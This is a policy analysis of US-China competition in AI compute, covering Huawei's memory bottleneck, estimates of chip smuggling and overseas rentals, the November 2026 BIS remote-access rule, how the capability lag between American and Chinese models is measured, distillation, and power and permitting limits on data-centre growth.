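As China makes more HBM, its memory shortage should ease and its weaker processors should matter more. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives a gap of about 99 times, so if Huawei relied on Chinese memory alone, it would make about 1% as much compute as Nvidia. If it also smuggled in ten times its domestic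 supply, it would make about 11% as much.

The processors are weak because their transistors are less densely packed. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC cannot close the gap without better lithography machines, which Epoch AI does not expect Chinese firms to build before the 2030s. Huawei can use larger pieces of silicon and put more of them in each package, but larger pieces are more likely to contain a defect, and one failed package wastes everything inside it. Huawei also plans to stack layers of processing circuits. The first stacked Ascend chip should arrive in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship its own stacked chip, with much denser layers.

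Huawei will nearly double the number of chips it makes this year. But worldwide additions of compute are growing faster than that, according to Epoch AI, so a firm that doubles its output each year still supplies a shrinking share of new compute.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Customs records suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Chip controls are not the only reason for this difference, since American companies have also spent far more on data centres than anyone else. Still, China's low share gives little support to the idea that controls on physical chips leak so badly that they are useless.

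### Chips that arrive anyway

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the compute in China at the time, and about 3% of the world's.

The researchers based their estimate of chip smuggling on two kinds of evidence. Indictments and investigative journalism describe chips that left legitimate supply chains ("diversion"), while reporting from inside China describes dealers and how much they sell ("resale"). Nearly every smuggled chip must go through both stages, so the estimates from each kind of evidence should roughly agree.

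The researchers estimated diversion by adding up public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this figure to allow for false or exaggerated claims and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. They estimated resale by multiplying the likely number of dealers by the likely volume each one handled, then adding an amount for buyers who do not use dealers. They produced a range of totals by repeatedly drawing random values for each uncertain quantity.

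| Evidence | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined estimate is a weighted average of the draws, with more weight on diversion because indictments give specific quantities. Its median is still closer to the resale figure because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging them raises the median.

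The range is wide mostly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI considers rates from 10% to 80%. If investigators had confirmed 200,000 diverted H100-equivalents, the true total would be 250,000 at an 80% detection rate and 2 million at 10%. The known cases are also few, and two of them, which involve employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the alleged volume. Courts have not yet tested most of the claims.

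Other estimates are broadly similar. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, put the 2024 flow at 140,000 chips, against Epoch AI's 169,000. But Epoch AI borrowed part of its resale method from that earlier study, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Customs data provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would have paid for about 180,000 H100-equivalents if all of it was spent on AI servers.

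Export controls can have an effect even when some chips are smuggled past them. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so Chinese buyers who rely on them get much less compute for their money. Tighter controls can also increase smuggling. The *Financial Times* found that more than $1 billion worth of banned chips entered China in the months when the H20 was restricted.

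Enforcement has been slow. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. The investigation became a criminal one, and the Justice Department later took it over. It was still open in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Singapore and Malaysia opened their own inquiries. An investigation this long can punish a smuggler and disrupt later shipments, but by the time it ends, any smuggled chips will have been used for much of their useful life.

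### Compute that China rents

A Chinese company can rent time on American chips in another country instead of importing them. This was generally legal until November 2026. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's compute. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reported that the Institute for Progress forecast a similar share, 24% by the end of 2026 and 31% a year later. If a fifth of the compute Chinese firms use is abroad and the world's chips are divided as Epoch AI estimates, those firms can use about 12 or 13% of the world's AI compute.

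Rented chips matter more for training the largest models than these figures suggest, because they sit in bigger clusters than most Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the computing power in clusters suitable for frontier training, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is more than Huawei will make in 2026. The White House has said that the Chinese lab Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to an interview with the policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*.

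These figures support Koonin's expectation that controls would leak through other countries. But rented compute is much easier to find than smuggled chips. ChinaTalk reports that three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants, so a government that wants to restrict it has few sites to monitor.

#### The November 2026 rule

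On 19 November 2026 a BIS rule came into force that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of compute. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

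TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the threshold at exactly 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. At roughly $40,000 each, the B300s would cost about $9 million, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. At peak speed, 758 H100s would take more than two years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The threshold is therefore low enough to catch serious training projects and many services that run finished models for users. It is also less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy each year without a licence.

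Sellers must now find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre cannot or will not explain who owns the companies that rent from it, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned. The rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to manufacture advanced chips for Chinese designers, and ChinaTalk relays reports that TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments as a result.

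The main restriction does not cover two kinds of rental. The first is the rental of chips in data centres inside the United States, because those chips are never exported. The second is rental for systems that only recommend products or content, such as the software that chooses the next video on a social media app, if the exporter reports them. This second exception could be large. One customer, which ChinaTalk believes to be TikTok's owner ByteDance, provides 69% of the revenue of the company that runs the two biggest Johor sites. The export-control specialist Chris McGuire warned that a broad reading would create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

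#### Does BIS have the authority?

American export law covers the movement of goods, software and technology, and a Malaysian data centre that rents out time on its chips moves none of these. BIS reached that conclusion in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), and Fedasiuk recalls that Commerce Department lawyers had found no authority to regulate such rentals even earlier. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate access through cloud services, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains, but it has not become law. BIS had supported the bill, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out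 that this suggests the agency thought it needed new legislation.

The new rule is meant to avoid the problem by regulating the chips. A seller who ships them to a data centre that serves Chinese customers is exporting goods for a restricted use, and BIS has long controlled exports on that basis. The rule's legal basis is weaker for chips already in place, because it treats a data centre's decision to start serving Chinese customers as a "transfer" even though the chips stay where they are.

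BIS also argues that its 2023 rule already prohibited exports to data centres that mainly serve Chinese companies, and it invites firms that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these claims about past business as open to challenge. Data-centre operators who relied on the older guidance would have an obvious complaint in court.

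The rule's origins also raise doubts about its enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS now has to decide on licences, interpret the exception for recommendation systems and punish violations under a rule that other departments imposed on it. ChinaTalk reported that, a week after the rule's publication, President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang.

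In ChinaTalk's model, the rule's effect depends heavily on enforcement. Each additional 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay the growth of China's frontier-scale compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The delay would be between five and six months if BIS stopped half of the rented compute, but only slightly more than two months if generous licences and exceptions reduced that share to a fifth. How this delay would affect the capability lag is a separate question.

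### Would looser rules do less harm?

Critics of the controls argue mainly that lost sales weaken American chip companies and that shortages push China to replace foreign chips sooner.

*Decoupling Risks* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that studies innovation policy, argues that companies that lose Chinese customers have less revenue, so they spend less on research and employ fewer people. CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* cites New York Federal Reserve research finding that export controls reduced the market value of affected American firms by $130 billion and lowered their profits and employment.

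The argument is weak for Nvidia at present because the company cannot make enough chips to meet demand. When it stopped producing H200s for China in March, it could use the capacity for customers elsewhere. Losing Chinese sales is more serious for firms with spare capacity.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined 30 leading semiconductor companies' research spending, patent filings and calls with investors since 2017, and found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation. The study appeared in November 2024, before the H20 restriction. The AI boom was also raising research budgets at the time, so the study cannot show how much more the companies would have spent without the controls.

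Abiri (2025) cites the same study in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which argues that technological leads over rivals are too short-lived to justify giving up safety rules. In a passage about how Chinese firms adapted to the controls, he infers from the 30 companies' higher research spending that the controls "strengthened rather than weakened competitive capabilities". But those companies are based in the United States and allied countries, so their spending cannot show that the controls made Chinese firms stronger. It is evidence about how the controls affected sellers, and it counts against ITIF's argument.

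Better evidence for that claim comes from *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which studied Chinese firms after the United States restricted exports of certain goods with military uses in 2007. It compared firms that relied on the restricted goods with firms that relied on similar goods just outside the rule, which separates the effect of the rule from the general growth of Chinese research. In the affected firms, imports of the restricted products fell sharply, while research spending rose by 49% and patenting by 41%.

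Patent evidence does not show how the same response will turn out in AI chips. Patents measure effort and invention, but a firm can file many without matching the world's best product. ASML and a network of specialised suppliers took decades to develop the most advanced lithography machines. Chinese chipmakers have had strong reasons to replace these machines since 2022, yet Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at about half of TSMC's density in 2030.

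Analysts also disagree about how much of the Chinese effort the controls caused. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* says the controls led to a more unified and urgent push, backed by public investment and government purchasing. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* counters that China had set targets for replacing foreign chip equipment in September 2015, more than two years before the first controls of this era. Both can be right, since the controls may have sped up an existing policy. When Washington offered chips again, the Chinese government restricted the H20 and was slow to approve the H200, which suggests that looser American rules would not end that policy.

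The amount of compute that looser rules would release is easier to estimate. Nvidia's first 250,000 H200s for China would equal 28% of Huawei's 2026 output. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to BIS for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those chips would have exceeded a year of Huawei's production by about a quarter, but according to ChinaTalk, BIS returned every application without acting on it.

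Supporters of selling more American chips to China hope the sales would take customers from Huawei and slow its progress. That could happen once Huawei has chips to spare. But while a shortage of memory limits its output and Chinese developers want more compute than they can get, H200s would mostly add to China's supply, and Huawei could still sell nearly everything it makes. The case for selling older chips becomes stronger towards 2028, as Chinese memory production grows and finding customers becomes as important to Huawei as getting components.

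## How much a shortage of compute holds back capability

About seven times as much of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States as to China, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months rather than years. This gap is usually measured as a capability lag, the time one group of developers takes to match what another has already achieved. The measure is useful here because a government that restricts chips is trying to gain time. How much time it gains depends on how quickly chips and algorithms improve, and on how much a developer with few chips can learn from rivals with many.

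### Measuring the lag

The longest record comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

A plain average of test scores would give a model as much credit for an easy task as for a hard one. The index avoids this with item response theory, a method from the design of exams. In its simplest form:

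probability that a model solves a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Researchers look for the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves that task half the time.

CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, used the same approach on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by April 2026. It ran nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and concluded that V4 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. The difference came mostly from the choice of tests. On a well-known public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 96%. On a private software-engineering test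 built by CAISI, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, more easily than to tests they have never seen. CAISI belongs to the department that runs the chip controls, but it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results.

Other measurements compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average lag of the best open models since January 2026 at four months. Most of those models are Chinese, so this suggests that China's lag in early 2026 was shorter than its long-run average. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found a similar trend in hacking skills, with recent open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

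In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest American models in a test of web-page coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) was a typical headline. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the blogger scaling01 calculated that K3 was about a month and a half behind the US frontier on an index weighted towards everyday coding and office tasks, but about five months behind on Epoch AI's index. Government testers then found a much larger weakness, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The most capable American models used known flaws in the Chrome browser's software to take full control of the program in 20 of 41 cases on average, while K3 did so in none.

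The excitement had faded by late November, when Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an Epoch AI comparison that put GLM 5.3, from the Chinese lab Zhipu, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. By then, Anthropic had released a model stronger than Opus 5.5.

### Why scores converge while the lag persists

By contrast, War on the Rocks cites a finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Arena had shrunk from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. Arena is a public site where people vote between two models' answers.

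The gap between two models' scores can shrink while the gap in months stays the same. If two students take the same exam every month and both approach full marks, their scores converge even if one is always half a year behind the other. Asking people to vote between two models' answers also distinguishes the models poorly. Voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

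The gap is also unstable when measured as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. At the end of November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the everyday-tasks index, 28% below the best American model's 65. New American models and a revision of the index each account for some of the change.

Estimates of the American lead in months usually start from a model's public release. This can understate the lead, because American labs often use their best models internally for months first. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead for this reason.

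The size of the lag also depends on whether it is measured backwards or forwards. K3's five-month lag is the time since an American model first performed as well as K3. A government preparing for a dangerous capability needs to know how long China will take to match the newest American model. For Mythos Preview, scaling01 projected eight or nine months, with a range from under seven to more than twelve.

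The broad tests that include private or unfamiliar tasks give fairly consistent estimates of six to eight months, and seven is a reasonable working figure.

### What a gap in chips should cost in time

A simple model gives an idea of what lag to expect from a shortage of chips alone. Suppose a developer's "effective compute" is its hardware multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Hardware grows by a factor *g* each year and efficiency by a factor *a*, so effective compute grows by *g* × *a*. A follower with the same algorithms but only 1/*R* of the hardware reaches the leader's present level after *t* years, when (*g* × *a*)^*t* = *R*. Solving for *t* gives:

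lag in years = ln *R* ÷ (ln *g* + ln *a*)

For the United States and China, *R* is about 7.2, and *g* has lately been about 2.5. With an illustrative *a* of 3, the lag is 1.97 ÷ (0.92 + 1.10), or just under a year. The most widely used published estimate of *a* is 2.8, from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. With that estimate, the lag is slightly more than a year. At these rates effective compute grows sevenfold a year, so a sevenfold shortage of chips causes a one-year lag.

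Each lab has only part of its country's compute, however. ChinaTalk reports an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. The table shows the formula's results for both ratios, with and without outside help, such as copying, that lets the follower get more out of each chip.

| Hardware ratio *R* | Boost from outside help | Predicted lag |
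|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | None | 12 months |
| 7.2 | 3-fold | 5 months |
| 16 | None | 17 months |
| 16 | 3-fold | 10 months |
| 16 | 5-fold | 7 months |

The Institute for Progress estimated a lag of 13 months without copying, based on how capabilities have risen with compute. The formula gives almost the same answer if hardware for the largest models grows fivefold a year, as it did from 2010 to 2022, instead of 2.5-fold. When everyone progresses faster, the same shortage of chips causes a shorter delay.

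It is hard to gain a long lead through chip controls because the lag in the formula grows only with the logarithm of the compute ratio. Halving a rival's compute adds only about four months to its lag, and each additional year of lag requires another sevenfold cut. The lag also lasts only as long as the compute ratio is maintained.

ChinaTalk's model predicts a hardware delay of five to six months if officials stop half of China's chip rentals. By the same arithmetic, the capability lag would increase by about two and a half months, because algorithms would keep improving in the meantime and hardware accounts for slightly less than half of the growth in effective compute.

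The model's results depend heavily on treating each country as one developer. If five American labs shared their country's compute equally and China gave all of its compute to one lab, the Chinese lab would have about 70% as much as each American lab. China has not done this, but a lab does not need a large share of the country's chips to train one good model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a single training run much less than a whole industry, which also needs chips for experiments and for serving users.

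### Better algorithms with few chips

The formula also assumes that the follower's algorithms are as good as the leader's. If researchers need large numbers of chips to find improvements, a country short of compute will fall behind on algorithms too, and its lag will be longer than the formula predicts.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations behind two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It uses the paper that introduced each innovation to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. Limiting researchers to either eight H100 chips or the compute that trained GPT-2 in 2019 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came from experiments on a single machine with eight much older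 chips.

Barnett infers that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, but his evidence supports a narrower claim. Published papers describe the experiments that worked and leave out most of the compute researchers used on failures or on checking that an idea still works in a large model. Labs use most of their compute for experiments of various kinds, which suggests that eight chips are not enough. Counting innovations also treats them as equally valuable, although some, including the transformer, save more compute as models get larger. The study leaves out any unpublished discoveries from closed labs. However, researchers under a strict limit would have designed experiments that used less compute, so the count may overstate how many innovations a limit would have prevented.

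The amount of hardware needed for a typical innovation has roughly doubled each year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. A Chinese lab can get that many for one team, but probably not for dozens of teams at once.

Epoch AI sees little reason to expect that a shortage of compute will make labs innovate faster than richer rivals and overtake them. DeepSeek has found several ways to save compute, but richer labs can run more experiments, pay researchers more, and read DeepSeek's papers.

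### Diminishing returns and falling prices

Even a permanent lag may matter less over time if the newest models are only slightly better than older ones. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make this case from a scaling law, in which *C* is the number of operations in training:

prediction error = 1070 × *C*^−0.155 + 1.7

The 1.7 is error that no amount of compute can remove. If a leader trains with 10²⁴ operations and a follower with 7.2 times fewer, the follower's error is about 0.07 higher. If both have a hundred times more compute, the difference is under 0.04, even though the leader still has 7.2 times as much as the follower. The paper also compares a developer who always spends $1,000 with a leader whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year. The leader's advantage grows at first, then shrinks, because cheaper chips and better algorithms help both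 developers, while each extra dollar improves the leader's model less.

Small differences in prediction error can matter on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without a mistake in 37% of attempts, compared with 13% for a model that is right 98% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect in their own model, where the leader keeps its advantage longer on tasks with many parts. Their law describes how well models predict human text, but labs now spend much of their compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem repeatedly and learns from its successes. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure that their result holds there. The gap between American and Chinese models in hacking, where attacks take many steps, is a reason to share that doubt.

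The evidence from prices is clearer. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This estimate covers what users pay to run a model, so it includes the effects of cheaper chips, smaller models and price competition, whereas *a* concerns training. At that rate, the price of a given level of performance falls about 4.5-fold in the seven months that a Chinese lab takes to match an American model. If prices track the compute a model uses, a country with a seventh as many chips as the leader could, in nine months, serve today's frontier capability to as many people as the leader can today.

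A chip shortage does more to stop a country from running the newest models widely than to keep last year's capability out of its reach. This is useful to a government worried about large fleets of AI agents, but it helps much less against a single dangerous ability, because one user may need only one copy of the model.

### Distillation and open weights

The observed lag of seven months is well below the 12 to 17 months the formula predicts. To close the difference, Chinese labs would need outside help that makes their compute 2.3 times as effective if *R* is 7.2, or about five times as effective if it is 16. The most likely source of that help is distillation. As the researcher Helen Toner (2026) explained to a Senate committee, this means prompting one AI model and training another on its outputs. The copying lab gets examples of skills that the original developer had to teach its model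 through expensive trial and error.

Distillation can be very effective on narrow skills. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from a larger model. It also cites an Anthropic report that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from Anthropic's models in five months. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of skills, distillation makes compute go several times as far, but not ten times. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese labs would trail by 13 months without distillation, and that distillation shortens that gap by about six and a half months.

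These two estimates fit the observed lag rather well, but both rest on sparse evidence, including some of the same DeepSeek experiments. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) accepts that copied data gives a model a good start but denies that it is the main cause of Chinese progress. Labs also learn from rivals' papers, hire their staff and buy last year's training data at a discount. All of these would reduce the lag in the same way, so it is hard to say how much distillation contributes.

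A better test began in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI started hiding more of their models' reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. Anthropic says these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If the Institute for Progress is right and the measures keep working, the lag should grow towards a year. They may not keep working, because resellers still offer access to Claude in China, and customers can still see a coding model's actions even when its reasoning is hidden.

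Open-weight models offer a simpler way round a shortage of chips, because a company can download a finished model and adapt it. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that the best adapted versions often match or beat the official release of the same size. They also found that, around major American policy announcements, Chinese developers began to copy open AI projects to work on much more than American developers did. The timing suggests that the announcements may have contributed to this, though Chinese policy had already favoured open source for years.

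*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models several routes to a capability at once. If each route succeeds at a constant average rate, the combined rate is their sum. Suppose a lab would take two years on average to develop a capability alone, one year to distil it and one year to get it from an open release. The combined rate is 2.5 per year, so the average wait is about five months. Blocking distillation raises the wait to eight months, while halving the speed of independent development, as a chip control might, adds only about half a month to the original wait. A control on one route therefore adds the most delay when the other routes are already closed.

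### How much of the lag is due to the controls

Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs, calls the controls "incredibly successful" and attributes the small lag to China's talent and its use of loopholes and distillation. That may be right, but the lag alone cannot establish it. American labs have more money, so they would probably have bought more chips even without the controls. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first rules took effect, so it does not show how large the lag was before them. The controls may also have offset part of their own effect by pushing Chinese researchers towards methods that use less compute.

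The causal effect of the shortage is the difference between Chinese labs' present lag and the lag they would have if they could buy any chip they wanted. Nobody can observe the second figure, so the closest substitute is to compare labs that a new rule affects to different degrees. The restriction on rented chips makes this possible because some Chinese labs depend on foreign data centres much more than others. Researchers could measure how far each lab trailed the American frontier before November 2026 and a year or two later, then subtract the change in lag among labs that mostly use chips inside China from the change among those that rented abroad. The first sign is consistent with an effect, as Zhipu has reportedly delayed its releases after losing access to advanced chips.

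The crackdown on distillation complicates this comparison because it began at nearly the same time. ByteDance could help separate the two effects. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, so a slowdown there would be easier to attribute to a lack of chips, unless the exception for recommendation systems protects the company's foreign data centres. Even so, the expected effect of two and a half months is smaller than the usual variation in the lag, and only a handful of Chinese labs are close enough to the frontier to include.

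## Changing the total supply of compute and the rules built into it

Export rules determine who gets advanced chips. Other policies affect how many chips the world makes, where their owners can power them, and what conditions come with using them. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. Since 2024 it has doubled about every nine months, or grown 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

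### What limits growth

Chip factories take years to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. The US government awarded the company $6.6 billion for its Arizona plants under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, but a similar subsidy agreed today would add few processors before 2030. Memory and packaging are tighter limits at present because AI chips already take most of the output. In 2024 SK Hynix announced a packaging plant for high-bandwidth memory in Indiana, also supported by public money, which it planned to open in 2028. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that forecasts energy use, expects shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment to last for years.

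Data centres take less time to build. The combined capacity of the 93 AI sites that the IEA tracks rose from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in the two years to September 2026. According to Epoch AI, the record size for a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Electricity is harder to add at that pace. The IEA forecast in November 2026 that the world's data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, twice as much as now, with AI accounting for about three-quarters of the increase. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* gives the same forecast in terms of capacity, with 120 gigawatts now and another 120 by the end of the decade. About 90 of the added gigawatts would be for AI.

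Compute cannot keep growing at its recent rate within that limit. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, which implies that sellers added about 13 million H100-equivalents. If yearly additions kept growing 2.5-fold, the world would add about 850 million more from 2026 to 2029. At the H100's rated 700 watts each, they would draw about 600 gigawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers. To fit within 90 gigawatts, the new chips would have to do more than six times as much computing per watt as an H100. Nvidia's B300 has about 2.4 times the H100's rated 8-bit speed but draws about twice the power, so it does only about 1.2 times as much per watt. Either the IEA's forecast is much too low or growth in compute will slow well before 2030.

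Wind and solar farms take one to five years to build, but transmission lines can take three to five times longer, so a law that speeds up permits for new lines will do little for this decade's data centres. But governments can restrict a site's electricity immediately by refusing it a grid connection. Some developers avoid the grid by installing gas turbines on site, though turbines are also scarce.

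Companies can raise money in months, but they commit it for much longer. In late October 2026, The Next Web reported Bloomberg's count of more than $3 trillion in spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total includes energy contracts, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. These commitments are an example of what Hughes called momentum, since a company that has signed a long lease must keep paying rent even if a new tax makes the site less attractive.

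A sales tax on data-centre equipment would probably have a small effect on the growth of compute. Many American states exempt this equipment from sales tax, and some Texas lawmakers want to remove their state's tax breaks. At the Texas rate of 6.25%, the tax on a gigawatt of computing equipment would be about $2.4 billion. Developers with fixed budgets could buy about 6% less equipment. Even if every government charged the same tax, it would delay the growth of compute by less than a month. If only one state charged it, the main effect would be that developers built in neighbouring states instead.

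### What data-centre pauses have done

By August 2026, most American states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new data centres (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide pause. Her order blocks permits for the largest AI data centres until July 2027 unless they pass an environmental and economic review (EC&M, *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation*). In November, Loudoun County in Virginia, the hub of the American data-centre industry, paused approvals for 12 months (Cornfield, 2026, *Virginia's Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*).

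Estimates of how much construction this opposition has stopped differ widely. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion the next quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). For the third quarter, Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reported an estimate of $130 billion in cancellations by the data service Heatmap Pro, but McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) put the figure at $64 billion. Some trackers count delays while others count only cancellations, and about 40% of projects do not disclose their cost.

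These totals also include projects that might not be built. In Texas, requests to connect to the main grid reached 474 gigawatts, five times the state's record demand, partly because developers can apply in several places for one project. When the grid operator, ERCOT, sorted the requests in September, it put only 66 gigawatts in its top tier, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

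Satellite images are a better guide to construction. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed* counts a building as started once its foundation and steel are going up. By that test, American developers started 8.4 gigawatts of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, down 28% from a record 11.7 in the second. Building starts fell from 96 to 65. In October developers started 4.6 gigawatts, the second-highest monthly total on record, although three large projects made up more than a third of it.

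The dip came soon after the New York and Texas pauses began, but contractors say their main obstacles are shortages of power and workers. Third-quarter starts were still 55% higher than a year earlier. One of October's three large projects was in Texas, where ERCOT had stopped approving new connections for large data centres.

Many local pauses on data centers have few projects to stop. Pima County in Arizona adopted a 120-day pause that does not cover the two projects residents had complained about, while Guilford County in North Carolina scheduled a hearing on a pause with no applications pending, according to TechRadar's *US counties are desperately trying to stop data centers from taking over*. Developers have also gone to court, and several places have withdrawn or replaced their pauses, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*.

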